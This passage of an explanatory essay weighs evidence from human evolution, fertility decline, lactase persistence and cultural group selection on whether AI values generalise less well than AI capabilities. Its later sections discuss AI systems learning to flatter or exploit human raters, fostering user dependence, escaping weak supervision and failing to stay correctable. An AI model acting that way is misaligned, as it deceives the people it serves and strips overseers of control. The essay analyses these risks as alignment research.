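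Other results suggest that the stories mattered, not only the time spent watching television. In areas with Globo, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a main character's name from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere. The effect on births was larger for women close in age to the heroines. A second network, which showed imported programmes, had no significant effect, but this is a weaker test because many of its viewers probably had Globo already.

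Copying therefore does reduce births, but in this case it explains only a small part of the decline. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the old drives. Births fell most in the years after soap operas about people who rose in society, so some viewers may have come to see small families as a route to success. They would still have wanted status and changed only their beliefs about how to get it. Others may have come to value independence for its own sake. Birth records can't distinguish between these explanations, and the Brazilian census did not ask about attitudes.

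### Did people always limit their families?

Kaj Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits and does not aim at fitness, and he thinks alignment researchers misread the history of family size. People could limit their families long before contraception and other new technology arrived, which is when behaviour stopped matching fitness in Yudkowsky's account. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 cases of infanticide in 141 births. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so producing descendants always depended on parents wanting to keep the child as well as wanting sex.

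Sotala adds that the number of children people want has long depended on circumstances. Foragers, who must carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. On this view, evolution gave people a set of desires and a way of weighing them against each other. Modern couples who stop at one or two children are weighing the same desires in the same way as foragers, in conditions that again make children demanding to raise.

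Surveys give this view some support. Sotala cites a poll in which only 22 per cent of people had no children and wanted none. In a United Nations survey of 14,000 adults, one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and cost, insecure work and fear of the future mattered more than rejection of parenthood, according to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller* (2026). But prosperity does not remove these obstacles. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia, and its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in about a decade, as IntelliNews reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. If parents judge what a child needs by what other parents provide, children may feel less affordable in a richer society.

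Sotala is probably right that the desires are old, but the forager's and the Swedish parent's choices had different consequences. A mother who had to carry two infants through the jungle might have lost both, so by giving up one she may have ended with more surviving children. The Swedes in Goodman's study could have raised more children with almost no loss of later descendants. The same way of weighing desires may have served fitness in one setting but not the other, which is all the argument about misfiring drives requires.

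Sotala acknowledges that birth rates have fallen, but considers this less important than the fact that most people still want children and go to great lengths for the ones they have. This is a reasonable test of whether a particular desire survived, and it suggests that the desire for children generalised fairly well, although it now leads to fewer descendants.

### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell, by contrast, measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. A commenter on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* makes the same case by comparing about eight billion humans with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 10,000 to one. On this view, it doesn't matter that some people use contraception, because the species as a whole has done extraordinarily well.

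Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we should expect to find ruins of earlier civilisations that died out that way, and we find none. This is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have reached that level of technology, and we can infer very little from one case about how often such species survive.

The AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing, with genes being only one example. By that standard, humanity may be doing surprisingly well even if people have few children, because it has a fair chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time.

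The main answer to Cannell is that selection does not reward a species for its numbers. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this harms the population. Suppose that carriers of some gene always have 5 per cent more children than other people, but that as the gene spreads it lowers everyone's fertility, by 20 per cent once everyone has it. The gene still takes over. In a population that used to replace itself exactly, each generation is then

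1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84

times the size of the one before. A process that can shrink a population in this way can't be aiming at a large one. Another commenter under *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* asks why, if one is going to add up genes across a group, the group should be the human species instead of all apes.

Grace's standard avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on genes, but it is very easy to meet, since even rocks persist. Survival is useful for almost any goal, so a species that wanted something unrelated to reproduction would still try to survive. An AI system might do the same, and its survival would not reassure developers who had wanted it to care about people.

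Another answer, from Soares, is that few men try to spread their genes through sperm banks, even if they understand genetics well. But this shows only that people don't have fitness as a goal, which was also true of their ancestors.

One defence, from the comments under Cannell's essay, is that a result can fall short of the maximum and still be a success. The richest people, for example, are rich even though they own only a small fraction of the world's wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that misaligned AI will kill everyone, which is much worse than delivering a small fraction of the best possible future.

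This is a fair point about how severe the failure is. Human numbers rose mainly because fewer people died, and people wanted to stay alive and keep their children alive for reasons unrelated to spreading their genes. Those drives served fitness very well as human abilities grew. The population figures therefore support the limited claim that imperfect drives can, for a long time, produce much of what selection favours. They don't show that the drives will keep doing so, and the fall in birth rates below replacement is a reason to doubt it.

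### Will low fertility last?

If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, a low birth rate could eventually rise again on its own. Suppose that a tenth of a population has three children per couple and the rest have 1.5, and that all children follow their parents' example. The average is 1.65 children per couple at first. The large-family group doubles relative to the other each generation, so after three generations it makes up 8/17 of the population, or 47 per cent, and the average is 2.2, above replacement.

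But children don't always copy their parents' family size. If half the children of large families have small families themselves, the large-family group shrinks from 10 to about 9 per cent in the first generation, even though its members have twice as many children. Similarly, in Gintis's model of altruism, a norm that leaves its holders with fewer descendants can persist if enough of other people's children adopt it.

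Real families are much closer to the second case than the first. Parents' and children's family sizes are positively correlated across the developed world, but early studies of the British upper classes put the correlation between mothers and daughters at only 0.04 to 0.21, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* reports that in France the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s, though most studies elsewhere found that it held steady or grew. These correlations reflect upbringing as well as genes.

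Models disagree about whether fertility will stay low. Collins and Page (2019) replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility in rich countries settles at a steady level with the assumption that it is heritable. In their model, fertility rose because people from large families became a growing share of the population, and world population exceeded the official forecasts. Kolk and colleagues (2014) modelled fertility as part of a culturally transmitted way of life. They also found that correlations between parents and children push fertility back up, but that it can stay low if new ways of life with small families keep appearing quickly enough.

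Birth rates have shown little sign of recovery so far. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, and no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any of them. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056. In 2024 the United Nations forecast a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. But in most countries the decline has lasted only a few generations, which is too short to rule out a slow recovery of the kind Collins and Page describe.

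If birth rates recover in this way, it will be because people who prefer small families left fewer descendants than others, not because selection changed what any of them wanted.

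## Did genetic selection catch up with culture?

Natural selection continued after people began to depend on culture. If a new custom made an old drive harmful, people whose genes gave them a slightly different drive would have left more descendants, and over enough generations the population would have changed. Selection could therefore have repaired some of the mismatches between human motives and genetic fitness. The number it could repair depends on how long a gene takes to spread.

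### How long a gene takes to spread

Suppose that a gene comes in two variants, and that each copy of the better one leaves more copies in the next generation than each copy of the other, by a small fraction s. If p is the better variant's share of all copies, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows by a factor of about eˢ every generation. From this, LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the approximate number of generations that the variant needs to go from a share of p₀ to a share of p₁:

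t = (1/s) ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

A gene variant with a 2 per cent advantage (s = 0.02) takes ln(9,801)/0.02, or about 460 generations, to rise from a frequency of 1 per cent to 99 per cent. At 28 years per generation, that is nearly 13,000 years.

The same formula applies to a custom if people copy it from one another at a steady rate. If the net rate of copying is 0.2 a year, the ratio of followers to non-followers grows by about a fifth annually. The custom then spreads from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in 9.19/0.2 ≈ 46 years, less than two generations.

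An advantage of 2 per cent per copy is also a high estimate. Pritchard (2023), in the textbook chapter *Natural selection*, estimates that the most strongly favoured human variants give people with two copies an advantage of about 3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent per copy. The formula also leaves out chance. Pritchard simulated 1,000 new mutations that each gave a 1 per cent advantage, and only about 11 spread through the population. The rest soon vanished, because a mutation that starts with one carrier can easily disappear if that person happens to have few children. A long time may therefore pass before a useful variant appears and survives, and the 460 generations begin only then.

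### Nine thousand years of milk

The best-documented case of genes following culture is lactase persistence, the ability to keep making lactase in adulthood. Lactase is the enzyme that breaks down lactose, the main sugar in milk. Most mammals stop making it by adulthood, and adults who no longer make it may get cramps and diarrhoea from fresh milk. In several cattle-keeping populations, different mutations that maintain lactase production arose separately and spread.

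Dairying came before selection for lactase persistence. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) noted in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the main European variant was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe, and that it would probably have been useless without a supply of fresh milk.

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) dates both early milk use and the spread of the lactase persistence variant. It draws on 6,899 fat residues in pottery from 554 sites in Europe and south-west Asia, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Carbon isotopes in the fat show whether it came from milk or meat. Farmers were using milk across much of Europe from the beginning, when almost none of them could digest lactose as adults. The earliest known person with the persistence variant lived around 4700 to 4600 BC. The variant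 did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC, at least 4,000 years after the first milk residues. It now makes up about 75 per cent of gene copies in the British Isles, but only 5 per cent in south-west Asia, where dairying began.

The usual explanation is that milk was nourishing, so the variant should have helped most where people used the most milk. To test this, Evershed and colleagues built a model in which the strength of selection rose and fell with the share of pots that contained milk fat. It explained the ancient DNA no better than a model with a constant advantage. The variant also makes very little difference today. In UK Biobank, a health database with about 500,000 volunteers, 92 per cent of people without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93 per cent of people with it. The variant had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children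 they had.

Evershed and colleagues suggest that milk was harmless to most people most of the time, but occasionally deadly. Diarrhoea is a nuisance for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving, and fresh milk may be nearly all that is left when the crops fail. Diarrhoea is also more dangerous for someone already losing fluid from an infection. The team used swings in population size as a rough sign of famine and settlement density as a rough sign of disease. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

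These ratios are large, but both measures are indirect, and a model based on sunlight also did better than one based on milk use. That result fits an older theory that milk supplied calcium to people who got too little sun to make enough vitamin D. Le and colleagues (2022), in *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, lean towards this theory because they found signs of selection on genes related to vitamin D and pale skin in the same period. Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, points out that people who can digest lactose get more energy from the same amount of milk. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* suggests that selection was strongest where crops were hard to establish. Several of these explanations could be true at once, since extra calories matter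 most to people who are hungry.

Whatever the cause, selection adapted people's bodies to milk rather than ending the habit of drinking it. Milk disagreed with many people at first, but they and their descendants kept drinking it for thousands of years, until a large share of them could digest it well. Selection could in principle have spread an aversion to milk instead, but a custom that a whole community follows is part of the environment to which genes adapt.

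### Hundreds of other variants

Lactase persistence is one of many such cases. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) searched the whole genome for similar changes, using DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration and mixing also change how common a variant is, so the team tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict their variants, beyond what their genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample predicted. They found 479 places in the genome that each had a more than 99 per cent probability of selection in a consistent direction, compared with at most 21 in any earlier study of this kind.

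The median advantage was small, at 0.86 per cent. A variant with that advantage per copy would need about 30,000 years to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so few of these changes can be close to complete. Akbari and colleagues estimate that there are at least 3,800 true cases, but that selection in a consistent direction accounts for only about 2 per cent of all change in variant frequencies.

Culture seems to have sped up selection. In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues inferred from the DNA of living people that selection over the past 40,000 years had been roughly ten times faster than over the longer span of human evolution. In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), Hawks attributes this to migration and farming, which brought people new climates, foods and diseases, and to a more than hundredfold growth in population, which gave useful mutations far more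 chances to appear. Akbari and colleagues likewise found that selection on traits related to immunity and the heart became stronger in the Bronze Age. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (2026), Barton, Rohland and colleagues found 40 signals of selection in a smaller sample of 1,862 ancient people from eastern Eurasia, and these closely matched the western pattern.

The count is uncertain. Earlier studies had reported selection on 38 variants outside the main immune region of the genome, but 20 of these failed the new test, mostly because population mixing had looked like selection. Akbari and colleagues checked their own method with simulations and in several other ways, but the field's record is a reason to expect some revisions. Hawks adds that their model assumes a constant advantage, so it probably missed many variants whose advantage changed.

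The advantages of some variants clearly changed over time. One variant, which makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to 9 per cent between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent, perhaps because different diseases became common. Another greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, a harmful reaction to the gluten in wheat. It has risen from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years, although people in the region had been eating wheat for much longer. It presumably protected its carriers against some infection. Selection therefore did not steadily adapt people to farming, and a variant that solved one problem could make another worse.

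### On a leash or out in front?

Biologists have reached opposite conclusions about whether genes control culture or culture controls genes in the long run. In the early 1980s, Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson concluded that natural selection acts to "keep culture on a leash". Genes help build the brains that people use to learn culture. If an inherited way of learning led people into customs that ruined their fitness, it would die out with them. On this view, culture can stray from what favors fitness for a while, but selection eventually removes the inherited ways of learning that let it stray too far.

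Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed the evidence for this view in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* and found little. The best example is that early stone tools barely changed for a long time, which may reflect the limits of the toolmakers' brains, though small populations could also explain it. Another is that languages tend to acquire colour words in much the same order, starting with black and white and then red, probably because of how people perceive colour. But genes don't seem to limit how many colour words a language ends up with. Both examples also concern what people can learn or see, so they are weak evidence that selection restrains what people want.

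Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine think that culture is ahead of genetic selection and that the gap is growing. Their main idea is cultural pre-emption, in which culture solves a problem before genes can. Glasses correct poor eyesight, which weakens selection against it. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, and this has slightly raised the chance that a daughter born that way will need the operation herself. In these cases culture has removed much of the pressure that would have made selection catch up.

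They also argue that humans are undergoing a major evolutionary transition, like the one in which single cells became multicellular organisms. In their view, culture is replacing genes as the main way people inherit solutions to their problems. Because hospitals, schools and governments belong to groups, people's survival comes to depend more on their group and less on their own genes. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* (2025).

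The theory rests on mathematical models, the measured speed of cultural change and a collection of examples. The examples are convincing individually, but many come from modern medicine, and nobody has weighed them against the cases in which culture created new selection. Ancient DNA suggests there were a great many such cases. For most of the past 10,000 years, new ways of living seem to have strengthened selection, mainly by exposing people to disease. Pre-emption may describe rich countries since the arrival of modern medicine but not the Bronze Age.

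Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, propose two measurements that could settle part of this. The first is

T_P = C / (C + G),

where C is the share of the differences between people in some trait that culture explains, and G is the share that genes explain. If culture explains 30 per cent of the differences and genes 10 per cent, T_P is 0.75. The second, T_ω, is the share of all variation in fitness that lies between groups instead of between individuals within them. If both numbers rise over the generations, the transition is under way. The two researchers plan a long-term project to collect the data, so for now the theory makes predictions but has no measured trend behind it.

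Even with good data, T_P would be hard to interpret. Parents pass on genes and customs together, and a factor can explain a small share of the differences between people and still be important. For example, people have two legs because of their genes, but genes explain few of the differences in how many legs people have, since accidents cause many of them. T_P could therefore rise because people's circumstances had become more varied, even if genes mattered as much as ever.

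### Did selection change motives as well as bodies?

Most of the well-established cases concern digestion, skin colour, blood or immunity. Akbari and colleagues compared the variants under selection with similar variants chosen at random. The selected variants accounted for 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in blood and immune traits as expected. The figure was 1.2 for behavioural traits and 1.0 for psychiatric traits, neither clearly different from chance.

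This isn't good evidence that selection didn't act on behavioural traits. Such a trait usually depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so selection on the trait barely changes how common any one of them is. The team therefore used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many variants. Over 10,000 years, the average scores for schizophrenia and smoking each fell by about 0.7 standard deviations. The average score for years of schooling rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.7.

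Nobody in Bronze Age Europe smoked tobacco or went to secondary school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affect, but the researchers could not identify it. Variants that raise the schooling score also tend to lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The scores also come from people in modern industrial societies, and Hawks warns that they may predict poorly for ancient populations, whose variants occurred in different combinations. The schooling result remained when the team used effects measured in East Asians, which makes it unlikely that European migrations produced it. But most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection has lowered the score over the past century.

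Two results come closer to the drives in the argument about AI. A variant that lowers the risk of alcoholism spread with an estimated selective advantage of 2.3 per cent. The gene makes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so the variant may change how alcohol affects the body without changing the desire for company or oblivion that leads people to drink. The polygenic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation. That would make sense if storing fat had helped foragers through lean times and then harmed farmers with a steadier supply of food, although skeletons show that early farmers were often badly nourished. Selection may have reduced people's appetites or changed how their bodies handle food, but a polygenic score can't show which.

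Better methods may not close this gap, because motives leave little physical evidence. Milk leaves fat in pots, but there is no comparable trace of how much a Bronze Age farmer wanted children or cared what the neighbours thought.

### Lasting changes and moving ones

A slow outer loop such as genetic selection can keep up with a cultural change that lasts, but not with one that keeps shifting. Dairying has lasted for 9,000 years, or more than 300 generations, which in northern Europe was long enough for a rare variant to become the usual one. If conditions had instead favoured the variant for 50 generations and its rival for the next 50, a 2 per cent advantage in each period would have raised the variant's frequency from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent and then brought it back to 1 per cent.

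Customs that affect family size change much faster than that. Suppose a variant that makes people want more children made up 10 per cent of gene copies a century ago and has had a 2 per cent advantage ever since. It would now make up 10.7 per cent. Family sizes can differ by much more than 2 per cent, but this would speed up selection only if the differences came from genes, and most of them seem to have other causes. Before such a variant could become common, work, schooling and contraception would probably have changed several times, and it might no longer lead to larger families.

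## Does the world correct mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values?

Genetic selection was too slow to keep human motives in line with reproduction, but that doesn't explain why human skills fared so much better. People can build bridges that rarely fall down without having genes for bridge-building. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. The prediction that AI capabilities will generalise further than values depends largely on this asymmetry.

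### One right answer, many possible goals

Yudkowsky sets out the asymmetry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Questions about what the world is like and which actions will change it have roughly one right answer. Someone who wrongly thinks a frozen lake will bear their weight finds out when they step on it. Yudkowsky writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A faulty way of forming beliefs also produces failed predictions, so training tends to correct that too.

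Goals differ from beliefs because two goals can call for the same actions throughout training. Helping people and winning their approval may do so, as reaching doors and reaching red things do in the maze example. Gradient descent then has no basis for selecting one goal over the other.

Like Soares, Yudkowsky also thinks that effective thinking has a fairly simple core that works in every field, while alignment has no such core for training to find. This part of the argument is more speculative, since nobody has described the core of thinking precisely enough to check whether good values lack one.

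*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that the asymmetry could continue after training ends. Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When the model later helps to design a suspension bridge, its figures are inconsistent or the simulated bridge fails in a storm, so it looks for the error and fixes it. Now suppose training taught the model to value both seeming nice and making people dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but no calculation fails because of it. If the model changes that desire, it will be because of its other desires, which could equally lead it to give up being nice.

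The essay draws the same contrast in humans. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but can ruin a mathematics exam, so students learn to calm themselves. Contraception stops the desire for sex from leading to children, and few people see that as a fault to correct. People sometimes alter their drives, for example by taking drugs that reduce their appetite, but they do it because they already want to be healthier or slimmer, not because hunger has stopped serving their genes.

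Capabilities also survive developers' mistakes better than values do. If developers mean to train a model on weather data and give it Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model still learns a good deal. But if they mean to reward sincere answers and reward agreeable ones instead, the model may learn to flatter users.

### How reliably does experience correct beliefs?

Experience corrects a belief only if people act on it and can see that it failed. Many people have cared for centuries about Jupiter's position in the sky, but astrology has survived because its predictions are vague enough to fit most outcomes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, considers a cynic's argument that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have made almost no progress in fifty years because they lack clear tests. Armies abandon an old strategy only after repeated disasters,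 and badly run companies carry on until they go bankrupt.

Byrnes thinks the cynic is partly right but exaggerates. People can also judge whether an idea is plausible and consistent with what they already know. Mathematicians built modern mathematics this way, long before software could check a proof. So a learner can improve its beliefs without getting feedback from the world on each mistake, although its judgement may be poor in fields where nothing ever tests it.

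Values also have consequences. If villagers consider it beneath them to work on their irrigation ditches, their harvests will be poor. They may then change their minds, copy a neighbouring village or move away. Human culture therefore offers a test of Yudkowsky's claim that the world does not correct mistaken values.

### Competition between groups

Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes, even if those virtues did little for each individual. Genetic evolution does not easily work this way. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) explains that people who move between groups take their genes with them, which soon makes the groups genetically alike. Within each group, selfish individuals also tend to leave more descendants than those who make sacrifices.

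Customs can keep groups different for longer than genes can. A woman who marries into another clan can't change her genes but may adopt its rules, especially if her new neighbours punish her for breaking them. In cultural group selection, norms become more common because the groups that hold them last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators than other groups. If this process is strong, norms are subject to something like the feedback that corrects beliefs.

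Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether groups die out often enough for selection between groups to matter. They used ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where many small groups were often at war. Between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

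A simple model shows what these rates imply. Suppose that groups without a useful norm die out at a rate e per generation, that groups with it never do, and that the survivors split to fill the gaps. If p is the share of groups with the norm, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. To go from 10 to 90 per cent of groups, the norm needs

t = ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

generations. At the median rate, that is 24 generations, or about 600 years. It would take about 290 years at the highest rate and 6,800 at the lowest. Real norms are unlikely to protect a group completely, so most would take longer. Soltis and colleagues' own estimate for the spread of a single norm was 500 to 1,000 years.

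This is fast by genetic standards but slow compared with copying. At the median rate, a custom would take about 1,260 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent. A gene variant with a 2 per cent advantage would take nearly 13,000 years, while copying can spread a custom over the same range in half a century. A norm could do harm for many generations before group extinction removed it, and by then the conditions that made it harmful might have changed.

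In New Guinea, a clan could go extinct while most of its members survived. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* describes the typical case among the Mae Enga, who lost 18 per cent of their clans per generation. A clan lost a war to its neighbours, and most of its members scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Most of the clan's genes therefore survived, and if the refugees adopted their hosts' rules, selection acted on norms and hardly at all on genes.

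Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, points out that many clans vanished but few whole cultures did. This seriously weakens the extinction rates as evidence, because clans of the same people share a language and most customs, so replacing one with another may change very little. The figures of several centuries apply only to norms on which neighbouring clans differed.

### Strict communes

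Selection on norms is easier to see where groups set out to live by different rules. Hundreds of American communes were founded and failed in the nineteenth century. All of them faced the problem that members could share the common meals and leave the work to others. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the demands that 83 communes made on their members, such as giving up alcohol, handing over property or remaining celibate.

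According to one theory, costly rituals and taboos help groups cooperate. Someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up meat, sex and private property to get them, so strict rules keep out the uncommitted and give members a reason to trust one another. A test of this theory compared religious and secular communes. The religious ones imposed more than twice as many costly requirements and lasted longer. Religious communes with more requirements also tended to outlast those with fewer, but strictness made no clear difference among the secular communes.

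The last result is hard to explain with the theory, since giving up tobacco is just as hard for an atheist. One possible explanation is that religious communes promised their main reward after death. A bad harvest could not disprove that promise, whereas secular communes promised a better life on earth, and their members could see when they didn't get it. If this is right, competition between communes favoured beliefs that experience could not correct, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Yudkowsky's contrast.

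The evidence is only correlational. Founders with very committed followers could demand more of them, and their communes might have lasted anyway. Long-lived communes also had more time to add rules and to leave records of them. Still, it is hard to see how having many burdensome rules could have been very bad for these communes' survival.

A group's values could be very bad for its members' reproduction. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members at their height and replaced those who died with converts and adopted children. Their communities lasted for generations under a rule that would leave no descendants if everyone followed it.

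### The case against cultural group selection

Critics doubt that competition between groups explains much about human norms. In 2016 Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham argued that self-interested individuals can create rules by bargaining and coercion. For example, older men might forbid younger men to court their wives, and everyone might agree to punish thieves because everyone owns something. On their account, such rules exist because they suit the people who made them, even if they also help the group.

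Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson questioned the evidence that human groups differ sharply enough in their customs to give selection between groups much to act on. Customs often change gradually across a landscape, as dialects do, so researchers who compare only villages that are far apart may see separate cultural groups where the variation is really continuous.

Another objection, from Carlos Santana and colleagues, is that people who copy a more successful group usually adopt only some of its customs. Converts to a new religion, for example, often keep their old festivals and spirits. The success of the group they are copying doesn't explain which practices they adopt.

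Richerson and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They argue that selection between tribes works alongside selfish motives and small-scale cooperation, and that it cannot be the only cause because there is so much conflict within tribes. That seems sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any norm could result partly from each of these causes.

Even if norms come from bargaining, as the critics propose, they still get feedback from their consequences, but mainly from the consequences for people with the power to change the rules.

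### What the feedback favours

Norms succeed when people copy, enforce or pass them on, or when they keep a group together. Such norms may not help people's genes spread or make their lives go well. For example, a norm that makes young men eager to die in battle can spread because it helps their clan take its neighbours' land, even though it shortens the lives of those who follow it.

*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers 1988) presents a model in which selection favours culture without making the population fitter. The model exposes a gap in an argument Rogers sets out, that cultural behaviour should generally increase fitness because selection would otherwise alter or destroy the capacity for culture. To use invented numbers, suppose that knowing how to find food adds 1 unit of fitness and that working it out alone takes away 0.3. Independent learners then always get 0.7. The first people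 to copy them avoid that loss and do better. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and outdated methods linger when conditions change. Copying stops gaining ground when copiers also average 0.7, which leaves the population no fitter than it was before copying began.

People who copy selectively, or who improve on what they copy, can do better than this, and the growth of the human population suggests that they did. But the model shows that natural selection can favor the ability to learn from others without ensuring that what people learn increases their genetic fitness.

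There is also evidence for Yudkowsky's idea that many goals are compatible with success. Richerson and colleagues report that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. Punishment can help explain this. If everyone punishes people who marry outside the clan, marrying within it is the safe choice, and if everyone punishes people who marry within it, the opposite is true. Either rule can last indefinitely, whereas punishment cannot change whether a canoe floats.

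*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that culture has nevertheless served people fairly well because, until recently, ideas needed human minds to invent them, remember them and pass them on. A custom that badly harmed its followers was therefore usually less likely to survive. This constraint allows celibate sects and ruinous wars, but it rules out a culture that flourishes for long without any people. The constraint weakens if AI systems can also create and spread culture.

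### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who blogs as Beren, thinks values should generalise further than capabilities. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren (2024) starts from a technical paper's suggestion that reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer, usually generalise better than the models they help to train. A reward model is often just a small addition to a language model and has received much less attention from developers, which Beren takes as a sign that judging is the easier task.

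Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Checking a mathematical proof is also usually much easier than finding one. Ordinary life seems similar. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. Adults have firm views about things nobody can yet do. Byrnes gives the example of opposing the creation of a super-plague without having any idea how to make one. So if an AI system learns people's preferences, those preferences may cover actions far beyond its present abilities.

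Beren adds that caution is simpler for values than for capabilities. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and do something else, but assuming that every design will fail doesn't help it work out how to build a working machine. Such caution helps only if the system recognises its uncertainty, however, and a system confident in a slightly wrong idea of what people want would have no reason to be cautious.

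Checking a multiplication is also easier than checking a plan. Everything needed to check the multiplication is on the page, while the effects of a new drug or an economic policy may take years to appear. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI list that people will be unable to predict the results of plans from an AI that knows much more than they do. Human raters also make predictable mistakes, and a system that learned to maximise their ratings would learn to exploit them. Beren accepts that reward models have such weaknesses, which a stronger model could find if developers trained it against those reward models without restraint.

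Beren also claims that very few human problems come from judging bad situations to be good. That seems too generous, given how many societies accepted slavery. The larger problem is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, as a successful con artist shows by understanding the victim's wishes and exploiting them. Beren's arguments make it likely that capable AI systems will understand human values. They give less reason to expect that the systems will act on them, and Beren admits to not fully understanding how training instils values in an agent.

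### How closely people supervise

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Optimists usually picture people working closely with an AI system. When it discovers a new option, they can say whether they like it, so their feedback keeps up with its abilities. Pessimists picture a system that keeps inventing things and building on them by itself. It creates its own distribution shift, as humans did when they invented ice cream and video games.

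To show the difference, Byrnes imagines a designer who gives early humans a set of sensible drives and then leaves for 100,000 years. One drive makes people enjoy high viewpoints, which help them spot food and danger. The designer returns to find people sitting indoors, admiring the view from a mountain in a video game. A designer who came back every week could have noticed the problem and adjusted the drive.

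The other disagreement is about how robust an AI system's motives are. Optimists argue that a firm desire to be helpful can guide a system in situations nobody foresaw. Pessimists doubt that this desire would survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options. The system might use its inventiveness only to solve the problem it was given, or also to find strange new ways of satisfying its own desires. Byrnes regards this as an open question that depends on the details of training.

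Byrnes leans towards pessimism, partly because close supervision may not last. People supervise AI systems now because they still contribute to the work, but they will have less to contribute as the systems improve. Supervision also passes on people's errors of judgement. Byrnes considers some government-funded research on dangerous viruses far too risky, but an AI that faithfully served those governments' preferences would help with it. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need a source of good judgement other than those preferences.

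### How much of the asymmetry remains?

Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if it means that values get no feedback. Clans lost wars and communes broke up, and some of their norms disappeared as a result. Parents, neighbours and developers correct values too. But this feedback pushes values towards whatever the people or processes providing it reward. A Shaker and a Mae Enga warrior would find that a given beam can carry the same weight, but their communities rewarded very different ways of life.

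For an AI system, the asymmetry therefore matters most when supervision is weak or mistaken. As long as developers can recognise bad behaviour and retrain the system, its values may keep up with its capabilities, as Beren expects. If its work becomes too complicated for them to judge, it will still become more capable by learning from failed experiments and broken code, but nothing as reliable will improve its values. Developers could try to give it a lasting desire to be corrected by humans. But as *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out, they would first have to instil that desire accurately, and it could go wrong in the same way as any other value.

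## How does gradient training differ from natural selection?

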